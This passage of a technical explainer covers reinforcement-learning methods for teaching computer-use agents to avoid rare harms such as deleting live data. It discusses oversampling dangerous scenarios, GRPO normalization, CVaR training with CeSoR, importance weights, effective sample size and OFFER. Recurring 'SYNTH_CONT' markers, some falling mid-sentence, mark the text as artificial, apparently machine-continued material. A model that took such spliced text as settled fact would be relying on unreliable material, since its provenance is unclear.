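In a simulator, the developer can also draw the folder's contents separately for each attempt, so that some of the 32 attempts face live data and others face junk. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) proved in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* that when one attempt in such a group of G has an extreme reward, its advantage can never exceed √(G−1) in size, or about 5.6 for 32 attempts. They also proved that the advantages of all the other attempts move towards a single common value, which removes the distinction between good and mediocre behaviour among them.

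At natural frequencies, about 3% of groups contain any live data. If half the attempts in a group check and one deletes live data, the advantages of a check and a harmless deletion differ by only 0.03, compared with 2 in a group with no harmful deletion. A larger penalty shrinks this difference further, while the harmful deletion's advantage stays at about −5.6.

In the enriched mix, the penalty regains some of its effect. While the agent is still deleting half the time, 97% of groups contain at least one harmful deletion. These groups have similar spreads, so dividing by the spread scales them all by roughly the same factor. Checking old folders scores better on average in this mix, so the agent moves towards checking.

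The agent does not learn to check every old folder. Once it usually checks, a group often contains a single deletion. That deletion gets an advantage of −5.6 if the data was live and +5.6 if it was junk, since a reward of 0 among thirty-one rewards of −1 is also an outlier. Four in five of these lone deletions remove junk, so the updates push the agent back towards deleting. In this simplified model, it would settle at deleting about 16% of old folders, although checking all of them has a far higher average reward on this mix.

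Drawing the danger separately also adds luck to the comparison. In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) gives the example of eight correct attempts, one of which a faulty grader marks as a failure. That attempt gets an advantage of −2.47 and the others get +0.35, though all eight did equally well. Sakib tested sharing all random events within a group instead. An agent trained this way under random tool faults succeeded 5.1 percentage points more often in the final test, but the experiment did not meet his preregistered criterion for faster learning. When the danger is hidden, sharing also brings back the problem of the division cancelling the penalty completely, which his experiments did not examine.

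Several changes to the method restore the penalty's effect:

- Dr. GRPO, a published variant, drops the division. Bay and Yearick show that the update then follows the plain average reward again, since subtracting the group mean only rescales it by a constant.
- *C-GRPO* (2026) divides by the spread over the whole batch, so a dangerous group and a junk group in one batch keep their relative sizes. With a natural mix the spread would still jump between batches with and without live data.
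- Girgis and colleagues normalize the task reward and each kind of violation separately and only then apply the weights. In the shared-folder case, weights of 200 and 1 would bring the threshold back to 0.5%. On the driving benchmark, this scored 0.774 in real scenes and 0.516 in synthetic ones, against 0.743 and 0.436 when they combined the signals first.
- *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), on caregiver agents, gives any attempt that breaks a safety rule a lower advantage than every clean attempt in its group, so no task reward can make up for the violation.

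A developer choosing between a larger penalty and a different mix of scenarios therefore needs to know how the training program normalizes rewards and whether the attempts in a group share the danger.

### Deliberate risk aversion

So far the extra caution has been a by-product of giving the agent practice. A developer may also want an agent that gives up some average reward to avoid disasters. A common way to state that aim is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average reward over the worst share α of episodes:

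$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \mathbb{E}\big[R \mid R \le v_\alpha\big]$$

Here v_α is the reward that a share α of episodes fall at or below. An agent that deletes every old folder loses live data once in 1,000 episodes. The worst 1% of those episodes are one with a reward of −200 and nine with a reward of 0, so the agent's CVaR at α = 0.01 is −20. An agent that always checks has a CVaR of −1. Checking has the higher CVaR at any α below 0.2, even though deleting has the higher average reward.

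Like enrichment, CVaR puts more emphasis on bad episodes, but the developer states the degree of caution explicitly, as α. CVaR also selects episodes by how badly they turned out rather than by whether danger was present. Once an agent handles live data well, the live-data episodes leave the worst 1% and training shifts to other failures, whereas an enriched mix keeps emphasizing live-data episodes until someone changes it.

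### How CeSoR trains for the worst cases

The standard way to train for CVaR is to run a batch of episodes and update only on the worst share α, which discards 95% of the data at α = 0.05. It also prevents the agent from learning from a good strategy, because episodes that use it are never among the worst. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) call this problem "blindness to success" in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*.

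Their test case is the Guarded Maze. The agent loses a point per step, up to 32, and gains 16 for reaching the target. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard demands a payment that averages 32. The short path has the higher average reward, and the long path has the better CVaR at α = 0.05. Their method, CeSoR, oversamples the guard and corrects for it. Each of its 250 training steps works as follows:

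1. The program runs 400 episodes, 80 of them with the guard's original settings and 320 with its current sampling settings, which make the guard more common or more expensive.
2. It gives each oversampled episode an importance weight, the probability of that guard under the original settings divided by its probability under the current ones. For stability, it clips these weights to between 1/5 and 5. The 80 original episodes get a weight of 1.
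3. It updates the sampling settings by the cross-entropy method, a standard technique for simulating rare events. It takes the episodes with the lowest rewards and sets the guard's frequency and price to their weighted averages among those episodes, so the next batch contains more of whatever currently goes badly.
4. It updates the agent on the worst share α′ of episodes, using the weights. This share starts at 100%, falls steadily over the first 80% of training and then stays at 5%. Greenberg and colleagues call this schedule soft risk.

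CeSoR learned the long path, but the standard CVaR method did not. During standard training, up to half the episodes in a batch took the long path, but none of these were among the worst 5%. In most training steps, all of the worst episodes had reached neither the guard nor the target and scored exactly −32, so the update was zero. Oversampling without the soft-risk schedule failed in the same way. The schedule alone exposed the agent to successful episodes, but it learned the short path. The agent needed to train on good strategies and on their results under bad conditions.

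CeSoR also did well on two other tasks. In a driving game where the car ahead braked hard in 0.2% of its moves, CeSoR reduced the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes by 28% relative to the baselines. On a server-allocation task, the standard CVaR method always ran eight servers, while CeSoR ran five by default and added more during peaks.

Greenberg and colleagues also proved that if the program could sample exactly from the worst share α of episodes, the variance of the update would be at most α times its usual value. At α = 0.05, the variance would fall at least twentyfold, which makes up for the discarded data. The proof assumes that the program knows the cut-off v_α exactly. Real gains are smaller because changing the guard's settings only approximates sampling from the worst episodes.

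The clipping matters if a developer uses this design for a much rarer danger. In the folder example, a dangerous episode should get a weight of 0.001/0.2 = 0.005. Clipping raises that to 0.2, which is 40 times too high, so the agent would learn as if nearly 4% of old folders held live data.

### Work since CeSoR

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) object in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* that CeSoR requires control over the environment's randomness, which they consider unrealistic in many domains. They combine an ordinary policy with an adjustable one, so the agent has to learn caution only where it needs it. Their objection is weaker for agents trained in simulated workplaces, because the developer builds the scenarios and decides which folders hold live data.

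*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) uses all the episodes by adding a second objective based on quantiles of the reward. On a maze adapted from CeSoR's, its agent settled on the safe path. The standard CVaR method failed again, and a 2025 method that caps high rewards found the safe path in only some runs. Luo and Delage left CeSoR out of the comparison because it needs control of the environment, so it is unclear which method works better when that control is available. They suggest combining the two.

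Researchers have also applied CVaR to language models. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 method that trains on the worst share of a model's responses, as scored by a model of human preferences. *RiskPO* (2025) uses a risk-averse objective to keep a reasoning model from becoming overconfident too early in training. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) is closer to oversampling, because its method learns to sample a model's own low-reward outputs more often and trains against them. This approach suits rare mistakes in ordinary situations, such as GPT-5.6's deletion of home directories.

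## How importance weights undo oversampling

A developer can oversample dangerous scenarios and still train the agent for the scenario frequencies it will face in deployment by multiplying each episode's contribution to the update by an importance weight. The weight is the scenario's probability in deployment divided by its probability in the training mix, so each episode of an oversampled scenario counts for less.

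### Why the weighted update is right on average

Let g(x) be the average policy-gradient term over episodes that start from scenario x, and let w(x) = P_dep(x)/P_mix(x). Averaging the weighted term over the training mix gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{mix}}\big[w(x)\,g(x)\big]=\sum_x P_{\text{mix}}(x)\,\frac{P_{\text{dep}}(x)}{P_{\text{mix}}(x)}\,g(x)=\sum_x P_{\text{dep}}(x)\,g(x)$$

P_mix cancels, and the sum that remains is the gradient of the average reward in deployment. Statisticians call an estimate with the right average unbiased. The full update is the policy gradient from before with one extra factor:

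$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{dep}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{mix},\;\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[w(x)\,R(\tau)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

In the folder example, the weights are

$$w_{\text{danger}}=\frac{0.001}{0.2}=0.005\qquad\qquad w_{\text{safe}}=\frac{0.999}{0.8}\approx 1.25$$

The two weights differ by a factor of k, about 250. With these weights, deleting every old folder in the enriched mix gives an average reward of 0.2 × 0.005 × (−200) = −0.2, and checking every folder gives −1. Both averages are the same as in deployment, so the agent again learns to delete old unlabelled folders.

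An enriched batch of 512 contains about 102 dangerous episodes, with a combined weight of 0.51. This equals the average number of dangerous episodes in a natural batch. About six in ten natural batches contain no dangerous episodes, but in nearly every weighted batch the dangerous episodes together count as about half an episode, averaged over about a hundred attempts.

The calculation requires every deployment scenario to have some chance of appearing in training, because a weight can only rescale episodes that were sampled. It also requires dangerous folders, meaning live ones, to look the same in training as in deployment. If every live folder in training carries a production label but only half of those in deployment do, a single weight of 0.005 corrects the overall share of live folders but leaves the label twice as common among them as it should be.

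### Where the weight goes in a modern update

Multiplying the reward by the importance weight has no effect in GRPO if all the attempts in a group share a scenario. They then share a weight, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it, just as it cancels a larger penalty.

The weight therefore has to multiply the advantage after normalization. In the earlier group, where 8 of 32 attempts check a folder with live data, the weight reduces each check's advantage from +1.73 to about +0.009. In a junk group with the same split, it changes each check's advantage from −1.73 to about −2.16. If the program doesn't divide by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO, the weight can multiply either the reward or the advantage.

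(*Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026), which builds on a GRPO variant, uses the term "importance weights" for something else, namely how much each token matters to the answer. Those weights are not probability ratios and do not correct for oversampling.)

A correctly placed weight restores the original frequency of dangerous scenarios, but GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can still hide how severe the harm is. When the danger is the same for every attempt in a group, the division teaches the agent to check only if the probability of danger is above 50%. Oversampling had compensated for this, and the weights cancel that effect. A developer who adds weights should therefore also drop the division.

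*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) makes the more general point that the choice of advantages determines what training maximizes. The simplest choice maximizes the average probability of a correct answer. Training only on correct answers, known as rejection sampling, maximizes something close to the average logarithm of that probability. Importance weights change how much each scenario counts in the average, but not the quantity being averaged.

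#### The ratio for an outdated policy

Training programs already use another probability ratio. A program may update the policy several times on one batch of episodes, so the current policy no longer matches the one that generated the batch. To correct for this, the program multiplies each advantage by the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. *Advantage Matching* (2026) tracked this ratio over whole episodes and found that its mean deviated from 1, a sign that the program generating the episodes and the program updating the model computed different probabilities for the same policy.

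Many programs limit this ratio to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. An action with a negative advantage stops affecting the update once its ratio falls below 0.8, because the policy has already moved far enough away from it. An action with a positive advantage stops affecting the update above 1.2. If a developer multiplies the ratio by the scenario weight before applying the limit, every deletion of live data has a ratio near 0.005 and a negative advantage, while deletions of junk have a ratio near 1.25 and a positive advantage, so neither affects the update. The scenario weight should instead multiply the whole term after the program has applied the limit.

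#### The critic

Some methods compare each reward with the prediction of a second network, called the critic, instead of a group average. A critic trained on the enriched mix without importance weights predicts −40 for deleting an old unlabelled folder, when the deployment average is −0.2. This error does not bias the update if the program only compares rewards with the critic's predictions, but it does if the program uses those predictions in place of later rewards in the episode.

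The remedy is to multiply the critic's squared error by w. For each observation o, the best prediction is then

$$V(o)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{mix}}[w\,R\mid o]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{mix}}[w\mid o]}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{dep}}[R\mid o]$$

Multiplying the critic's target by w, instead of its error, leaves out the division by the average weight. That is harmless only if the weights average 1 for each observation. They do for the old unlabelled folder, but a folder with a production label is nearly always live in the enriched mix, so its weights average about 0.015. The critic would predict about −1 for deleting it, while the true average in deployment is −67.

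### The rare-event method of Frank, Mannor and Precup

Frank and colleagues put their weights on the target, which is correct in their setting because the rare event happens after the state that the critic evaluates. They modelled the environment as a mixture:

$$p(s'\mid s,a)=(1-\varepsilon(s))\,f(s'\mid s,a)+\varepsilon(s)\,g(s'\mid s)$$

From state s, a rare event occurs with probability ε(s), and g then determines the next state s′. Otherwise f determines it, and only f depends on the agent's action a. The simulator raises the event's probability to ε̂(s) and leaves f and g alone, so the weights have the same form as in the folder example:

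$$w=\begin{cases}\varepsilon(s)/\hat\varepsilon(s) & \text{if the event occurs}\\[2pt] (1-\varepsilon(s))/(1-\hat\varepsilon(s)) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Their algorithm estimates the value of each state, meaning the total future reward a fixed policy can expect from it, with later rewards counting for less. It also adjusts ε̂ as it runs:

1. It starts with ε̂ = 1/2 in every state.
2. At each step, it draws the event with probability ε̂ and observes the reward and next state.
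3. It moves the value of the current state towards w times the sum of the reward and the discounted value of the next state.
4. It updates running estimates of how much rare events (T) and ordinary transitions (U) contribute to the value of the state.
5. It sets ε̂ to |T|/(|T| + |U|), within limits that keep both kinds of transition possible.

The algorithm thus samples the event in proportion to its share of the value. If the policy deletes every old folder, the entire loss comes from live data, so ε̂ rises to its upper limit. If the policy checks every folder, live data accounts for a thousandth of the loss, and ε̂ falls to the natural rate of 0.001. This sampling is efficient for evaluating a fixed policy but not for training one, because an agent that always checks can learn how much loss deletion causes only by sometimes deleting live data.

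The method requires the value of ε and a way to recognize the event when it happens, but it does not require f or g. In the test with an event probability of 0.001, it did almost as well as an earlier algorithm that was given every transition probability and could change them all. In a second test, the policy managed a telecommunications network that linked ten cities, and each link failed about once every four years. The network had no spare routes, so any failure cut off traffic. The algorithm raised the daily chance of a failure from about 0.9% to 15.5%, or one failure per link every 54 days. Its estimates settled quickly, while those of the conventional method fluctuated for a long time before reaching the same value.

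The gain did not carry over when the agent was also learning what to do. In a follow-up master's thesis in 2009, Frank let an agent design the ten-city network, and it learned nearly identically with and without weighted oversampling. The agent first built far more links than it needed and pruned them later, so for most of training a failed link lost no traffic and the agent could learn little from it.

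Siew, Sharma and colleagues (2022) had more success in *FIRE*, where an agent decides which server should run a mobile user's service and whether to keep a backup elsewhere. Servers fail 1% of the time. In the smaller test, the penalty is 4,000 for a failure without a usable backup and between 2 and 10 for ordinary delays. With weighted oversampling, the agent learned to keep backups, which increased penalties during normal operation but avoided most of the penalties from failures. Agents trained at the natural failure rate did not learn this. At that rate, the expected penalty for going without a backup is 40 per step, so keeping backups was still justified after the weights corrected for oversampling.

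### Dangers the agent creates itself

Both of those methods assume that failures happen regardless of what the agent does, but many of a computer agent's accidents begin with its own actions. Suppose an agent moves the only copy of some live data into a temporary folder and empties that folder ten steps later. To give the agent more practice with this danger, the developer starts 20% of training episodes just after the move.

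The right weight for these episodes depends on how often the agent makes that move in deployment, and this changes as the agent learns. If it happens in 1% of episodes at first, the weight is 0.01/0.2 = 0.05. Once the agent makes the move in only 0.1% of episodes, the weight should be 0.005, so the old weight is ten times too large. Also, because the episode starts after the move, no term in the sum makes the move less likely. The agent therefore practises recovering from the mistaken move but not avoiding it.

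Weights on starting conditions do not have these problems. An episode's probability is the probability of its scenario times the probabilities of every later action and tool response. Once the scenario is fixed, the later factors are the same in training and deployment, so they cancel from the ratio, even if the agent's actions create the danger. For example, the developer can oversample requests to clean up a nearly full disk that also holds live data. The agent then takes the risky action as often as it would under its current policy, and the update includes that action.

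Paul, Osborne and Whiteson (2018) studied this kind of oversampling in *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, with conditions such as wind that the simulator draws once per episode. They argued that importance weights were not feasible for estimating average reward in their setting because the weights would depend on unknown transition probabilities. That objection seems too strong if the simulator records which condition it drew, because the developer then needs only that condition's probabilities with and without oversampling.

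A developer can also raise the chance of an event partway through an episode, such as a backup failing, as long as the simulator specifies the event's natural probability at that point. The episode's weight is then the product of the weights for each step, so weights can vary widely between episodes. Over longer periods, even starting conditions may depend on the agent, since users could give riskier work to an agent they have come to trust. The developer then has to measure the deployment frequencies again.

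### Whether weights matter in large networks

A correct weight can still have no lasting effect on a large network. Byrd and Lipton raised this worry in 2018 with the cat-and-dog experiments discussed above. They also compared 17 differently weighted models, each a majority vote over nine training runs. On average, 82% of these models agreed on the label of a test image. Runs that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time. They found that L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, restored some of the weights' influence, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. They saw no principled way to choose how much regularization a given set of weights needs.

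Xu and colleagues replied that importance weights are still useful because training on separable data is faster when examples near the decision boundary get larger weights.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attributed the fading effect of importance weights to the loss function, the formula that scores the network's errors. With the usual losses, the penalty on an example shrinks roughly as e^(−m), where m is the margin by which the network classifies it correctly. Since 250 × e^(−m) ≈ e^(−(m − 5.5)), a weight of 250 has about the same effect as reducing the margin by 5.5, which becomes negligible as margins grow during training. If the penalty instead shrinks as 1/m, a weight of 250 is like dividing the margin by 250, which matters however large the margin becomes. Losses of this kind improved test accuracy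 by up to 9% over weighted versions of the usual loss. However, in the simulations with a 1/m penalty, the best weight was the cube of the ordinary frequency ratio, so a developer could not treat the weights as a simple correction for frequency.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) were more pessimistic in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. They proved that very wide networks trained to zero error end up close to the same solution with or without weights, even if the weights change during training. In the simplest case they analysed, training from a given starting point can reach only one perfect solution, and the weights affect only the path to it. Regularization helps only if it is strong enough to make the network fit its training data noticeably worse. The two papers are compatible, since Zhai and colleagues also suggest new loss functions.

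These results mostly concern networks that can fit every training example perfectly, which an agent facing hidden danger usually cannot do. If two old folders look identical and one holds live data, no policy gives the best action for both. This situation is closer to the overlapping case in Xu and colleagues' analysis, where weights do determine the solution. Reinforcement learning also keeps generating new episodes, and developers stop training early. Weights should therefore matter for agents, unless the agent trains on so few scenarios that it memorizes which folders are live.

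There is little direct evidence from language models. In the CAPE-Bench experiment, Dong and colleagues' models learned to act without checking, as they would if the importance weights worked and the effective danger rate was 10%. But if all attempts in a group face the same danger, GRPO's division by the standard deviation would also favour acting without checking at any danger rate below 50%, so the result does not isolate the effect of the weights.

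*Informed Masking* (Yu, Sangineto and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison, using a diffusion language model, which writes by filling in hidden tokens. Reinforcement learning for such models hides parts of an answer at random and has the model restore them. Yu and colleagues instead hid tokens more often when the surrounding text determined them, and tested this with and without weights to correct for the biased choice.

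| Strength of the bias | MATH-500, no weights | MATH-500, weights | Countdown, no weights | Countdown, weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.3 | 37.2 | 61.3 | 62.4 |
| 1.5 | 37.0 | 37.1 | 63.3 | 63.0 |
| 2 | 36.9 | 36.8 | 66.2 | 65.1 |

The figures are percentages of problems solved. Ordinary random hiding scored 35.5 on MATH-500's mathematics problems and 60.6 on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. The benefit of choosing better examples therefore remained after the correction, which is encouraging for developers who want both extra practice and deployment frequencies. But neither task involves a decision like how to treat an old folder, where the best choice depends on how common danger is, so equal scores cannot show whether the weights would keep an agent's caution in line with deployment.

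### Weighting or resampling

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that a developer can emphasize a prompt either by multiplying its gradient or by sampling it more often. Both have the same average effect on a plain policy gradient, so a developer could also undo enrichment by discarding dangerous episodes until the natural proportions return. In an enriched batch of 410 ordinary and 102 dangerous episodes, the developer would keep an average of 0.41 dangerous ones. This discards nearly all the experience gained from oversampling, whereas weighting uses all of it.

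Resampling has practical advantages over weighting. GRPO's normalization can cancel a weight applied in the wrong place, but it cannot cancel a change in how often a scenario appears. Removing images also changed Byrd and Lipton's networks when weights did not, and they suggested this approach as an alternative to weighting for large training sets.

Extra sampling can also help when all attempts in a group earn the same reward, which leaves no learning signal for a weight to multiply. *Reinforce-Ada* notes that, as models improve, this can happen on more than half of prompts even with 32 attempts each. More attempts may eventually produce one with a different reward. For a developer who wants the agent to practice dangerous scenarios but wants the objective to reflect deployment frequencies, it makes sense to oversample those scenarios when generating episodes and apply the weights when updating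 the agent.

### What full correction gives up

Full correction makes the agent only as careful as the reward justifies. If the base rate is 0.001 and checking an old folder carries a penalty of 1, checking is worthwhile only when the penalty for losing live data exceeds 1,000. Suppose that penalty should be 2,000 but the developer set it to 200. An agent trained on the enriched mix without weights would still check old folders, so the error would stay hidden. An agent trained with weights would delete them unchecked, causing an average harm of 2 per folder to avoid a penalty of 1. Developers should therefore review the penalties for rare harms before applying full correction.

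Weights also remove some of the learning speed that oversampling was supposed to provide. The roughly 1,000 labelled folders with live data in 20 enriched batches have a combined weight of only five. Their average effect on the agent is no stronger than in the natural mix, although it is much steadier.

Paul and colleagues' experiments suggest that training with an exact correction can work poorly. One of their baselines ran every possible condition and weighted each gradient by the condition's true probability. This baseline performed worse than their method, which did not correct the bias in each update but chose the training conditions predicted to most improve average reward at the true frequencies.

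Developers can recover some of the learning speed without distorting the agent's caution. The best action after an observation depends only on the share of danger among episodes that look alike, so a developer can multiply the weights of all folders with a production label, junk and live alike, by 100. By weight, a third of the labelled folders still hold live data, so checking them remains right for the same reason as in deployment, and the agent learns to check from a much stronger signal. With shared parameters, the larger weights may still make the agent somewhat more cautious with unlabelled folders.

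## The variance that importance weights add and remove

Importance weights make the average update correct, but a single batch can still be far off. Importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy, but it can also give infinite variance (Owen, *Monte Carlo*, 2018). If each episode gets one weight, as in the folder example, the weighted enriched mix gives a much more precise estimate of the rare danger than a natural mix does, and slightly less precise estimates of everything else. If a program multiplies weights over hundreds of steps, a few episodes can determine the whole update.

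### Effective sample size and what it misses

Suppose a program averages N terms of the form w·g, where w is an episode's weight and g is its contribution to the gradient. If the size of g has nothing to do with w, the variance of the average is about E[w²] times what N unweighted deployment episodes would give. The effective sample size is the number of deployment episodes that would give the same variance:

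$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{mix}}[w^2]}\approx\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The second moment, E[w²], follows from the definition of the weights:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{mix}}[w^2]=\sum_x P_{\text{mix}}(x)\left(\frac{P_{\text{dep}}(x)}{P_{\text{mix}}(x)}\right)^2=\sum_x\frac{P_{\text{dep}}(x)^2}{P_{\text{mix}}(x)}=1+\frac{(q-p)^2}{q(1-q)}$$

The last step applies when there are only two kinds of episode, dangerous and safe. In the folder example, the second moment is about 1.25, so the effective sample size is 80% of the batch, or 410 of 512 episodes.

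That suggests weighting wastes a fifth of the data, but the picture changes if we ask how well a batch measures the share of dangerous episodes. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give the standard error of such an estimate relative to the true value. For a natural batch and a weighted enriched batch of 512, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.999}{0.512}}\approx 1.40\qquad\qquad\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{qN}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.8}{102.4}}\approx 0.09$$

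The typical error falls from 140% of the true share to 9%. The variance falls by a factor of exactly k, about 250, so a natural batch would need about 128,000 episodes to match the enriched one. The 80% applies only to the ordinary episodes, whose number drops from about 511 to 410.

*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) traces the problem to the approximations behind the formula, which leave out g. As a result, the formula can never give a value above N, even when weighting lowers the variance. It also doesn't reflect how poorly a sample estimates the probability of rare events. In one of the paper's examples, the samples come from the target distribution itself, so every weight is 1 and the effective sample size stays at N, but the relative error of a tail probability grows without limit as the event becomes rarer. Similarly, a natural batch of 512 folders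 has the maximum effective sample size of 512, yet six in ten such batches contain no live data.

Elvira and colleagues suggest multiplying each weight by the size of g before applying the formula. If the training program uses Dr. GRPO and all attempts at a request share a folder, a live folder produces a gradient 199 times as large as a junk folder does, because the two actions differ in reward by 199 in a live folder and by 1 in a junk folder. With this adjustment, 512 natural episodes are worth about 18 on average, and 512 weighted episodes from the enriched mix are worth about 508. The result for a single batch can still be misleading, since a natural batch without live data scores 512 under either formula.

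### The mix that minimises variance

The same reasoning shows which training mix gives the steadiest update. Let G(x) be the root-mean-square size of the gradient from scenario x. The part of the variance that depends on the mix is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{mix}}\big[w(x)^2G(x)^2\big]=\sum_x\frac{P_{\text{dep}}(x)^2\,G(x)^2}{P_{\text{mix}}(x)}$$

Giving a scenario more probability shrinks its own term but enlarges the others. The sum is smallest when a small shift in probability between any two scenarios makes no difference, which happens when

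$$P_{\text{mix}}^*(x)\;\propto\;P_{\text{dep}}(x)\,G(x)$$

*Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) gives the corresponding rule for estimating an average, which replaces G with the size of the quantity being averaged.

For old folders with a gradient ratio of 199, the best share of live data is 0.001 × 199 / (0.001 × 199 + 0.999), or about 17%. The running example's 20% is almost as good. In units where a junk folder's gradient has size 1, the sum is 40.6 for the natural mix, 1.45 at 20% and 1.44 at the optimum.

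Standard GRPO removes this benefit when all attempts share a folder, because dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards gives live and junk folders gradients of equal size. The mix that minimises variance is then the deployment distribution, and enriching and reweighting raises the sum by 25%. A developer who plans to correct with weights therefore has another reason to drop the division.

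Corso and colleagues note that the ideal way to estimate only the probability of failure is to sample nothing but failures, in proportion to how likely each one is. Every weight would then equal the failure probability and the estimate would have no variance, but calculating the weights would require already knowing that probability. Training also needs safe episodes, because they determine how much reward the agent loses by being cautious.

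### OFFER

A developer rarely knows the gradient sizes in advance, and they change as the agent learns. Ciosek and Whiteson (2017), in *OFFER*, adjust the training mix automatically. OFFER, short for off-environment reinforcement learning, assumes a simulator with settings ψ, such as the probability of a storm, that the developer can change in simulation but not in the real world. Each iteration has three steps:

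1. The program runs one episode with the current policy and the current settings.
2. In the primary optimisation step, it multiplies the policy gradient by the importance weight for the environment's part of the episode and updates the policy parameters θ.
3. In the secondary optimisation step, it adjusts ψ to reduce the variance of the weighted gradient, summed over all policy parameters.

The weighted gradient has the same average under any valid settings, so the third step only has to reduce its mean square. With f_ψ for the probability of an episode τ under the current settings and g for its unweighted gradient, the direction of the adjustment is

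$$\Delta\psi\;\propto\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim f_\psi}\Big[w(\tau)^2\,\lVert g(\tau)\rVert^2\,\nabla_\psi\log f_\psi(\tau)\Big]$$

This looks like a policy gradient for the simulator, with the squared size of the weighted gradient as the reward. Episodes that would cause a large jump in θ become more common, which lowers their weights and makes those jumps smaller. A single episode gives a noisy estimate of the simulator's gradient, so Ciosek and Whiteson smooth the estimates with Adam, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients.

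The primary step needs a different optimiser because some policy parameters may matter only during the rare event, where penalties are much larger. A learning rate that suits those parameters would be far too small for the rest. OFFER gives each parameter its own rate by dividing its gradient by a running average of its second derivative (its entry on the diagonal of the Hessian matrix). Both quantities grow with the penalties, so the scale cancels. Adam could also set separate rates, but it divides by the root of the average squared gradient. The update would then not be a linear function of the gradient, so reducing the gradient's variance would not necessarily reduce the update's variance.

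#### The mountain-car tests

In mountain car, a standard test problem, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Ciosek and Whiteson added an event that has a 1% chance of happening in each episode. The event shifts the landscape to the right, which changes when the car should drive forwards or backwards, and multiplies every penalty by 1,000. OFFER could adjust the event's probability, while the baseline used only the primary step and kept the probability at its natural 1%. Each result is an average over 48 runs.

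In one test the agent could see whether the event was happening and had separate parameters for each case. OFFER raised the event's probability to about 0.8 and learned to handle it, but learned more slowly than the baseline on normal episodes. The baseline learned to drive in normal episodes, but these contributed so little to the average penalty that its overall performance barely improved.

In another test, the event was hidden from the agent, so it needed one policy for both landscapes. The right compromise depended on the true 1% rate as well as the penalties, and the importance weights kept that rate in the objective. OFFER raised the event's probability to about 0.9 and again did much better. It also caught up with the baseline on normal episodes, because the two landscapes were similar enough for practice on one to help with the other.

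The learned rates are close to what the variance rule predicts. If the event makes gradients 1,000 times larger, the best share is 0.01 × 1,000 / (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99), or about 91%. At a share of 0.9, the conventional effective sample size is about 10% of the actual sample size, so a developer who judged the mix by effective sample size would have rejected it.

In a harder version with four settings, the event occurred only if two triggers coincided. OFFER raised the probability of both triggers, while the final values of two less important settings, for slippery and jittery conditions, varied between runs. It also learned to control a simulated robot arm that was occasionally close to a wall, which the baseline never learned to do. OFFER improved on the method of Frank and colleagues by finding the rare event automatically, whereas they had to specify it beforehand. However, these policies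 were tiny compared with language models. OFFER also can't learn to sample an event more often until it has encountered it, which takes about 1,000 episodes for a danger with a base rate of 0.001.

### Weights that multiply over a long episode

The episode's weight in the folder example depends on one fact. Now suppose a backup can fail at any step, independently of other steps, with a natural probability of 0.001, and the developer raises this to 0.01. A step with a failure gets a weight of 0.1 and a step without one gets 0.999/0.99 ≈ 1.009. The episode's weight is the product over all T steps, and for independent steps the second moments multiply too:

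$$\frac{N_{\text{eff}}}{N}=\left(1+\frac{(0.01-0.001)^2}{0.01\times 0.99}\right)^{-T}\approx 1.0082^{-T}$$

After one step, the effective sample size is more than 99% of the number of episodes. It falls to about 20% after 200 steps and about 0.03% after 1,000 steps. The table shows why it is so small after 1,000 steps.

| Failures in the episode | Share of deployment episodes | Share of training episodes | Importance weight |
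|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.004% | 8,500 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.04% | 840 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.2% | 84 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 99.7% | 8.3 or less |

Training episodes contain ten failures on average, while deployment episodes contain one. Nearly three quarters of deployment episodes have at most one failure, but a batch of 512 training episodes has only about a 22% chance of containing any such episode. When one appears, its enormous weight outweighs the rest of the batch. QuantEcon's *Computing Mean of a Likelihood Ratio Process* describes a similar product of likelihood ratios, whose average is exactly 1 at every length even though the product converges to zero in almost every run.

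In this case the low effective sample size is a real warning, because the batch contains too few episodes that resemble deployment. For example, *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) used the records of 44,894 stroke patients to estimate how well a different treatment policy would have worked. The largest cumulative weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴, and the effective sample size was 93.6 patients.

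### Remedies and their biases

The simplest remedy is to multiply fewer weights. If the developer raises the failure rate in only ten steps of the episode, the effective sample size stays at about 92%, and the weights remain exact.

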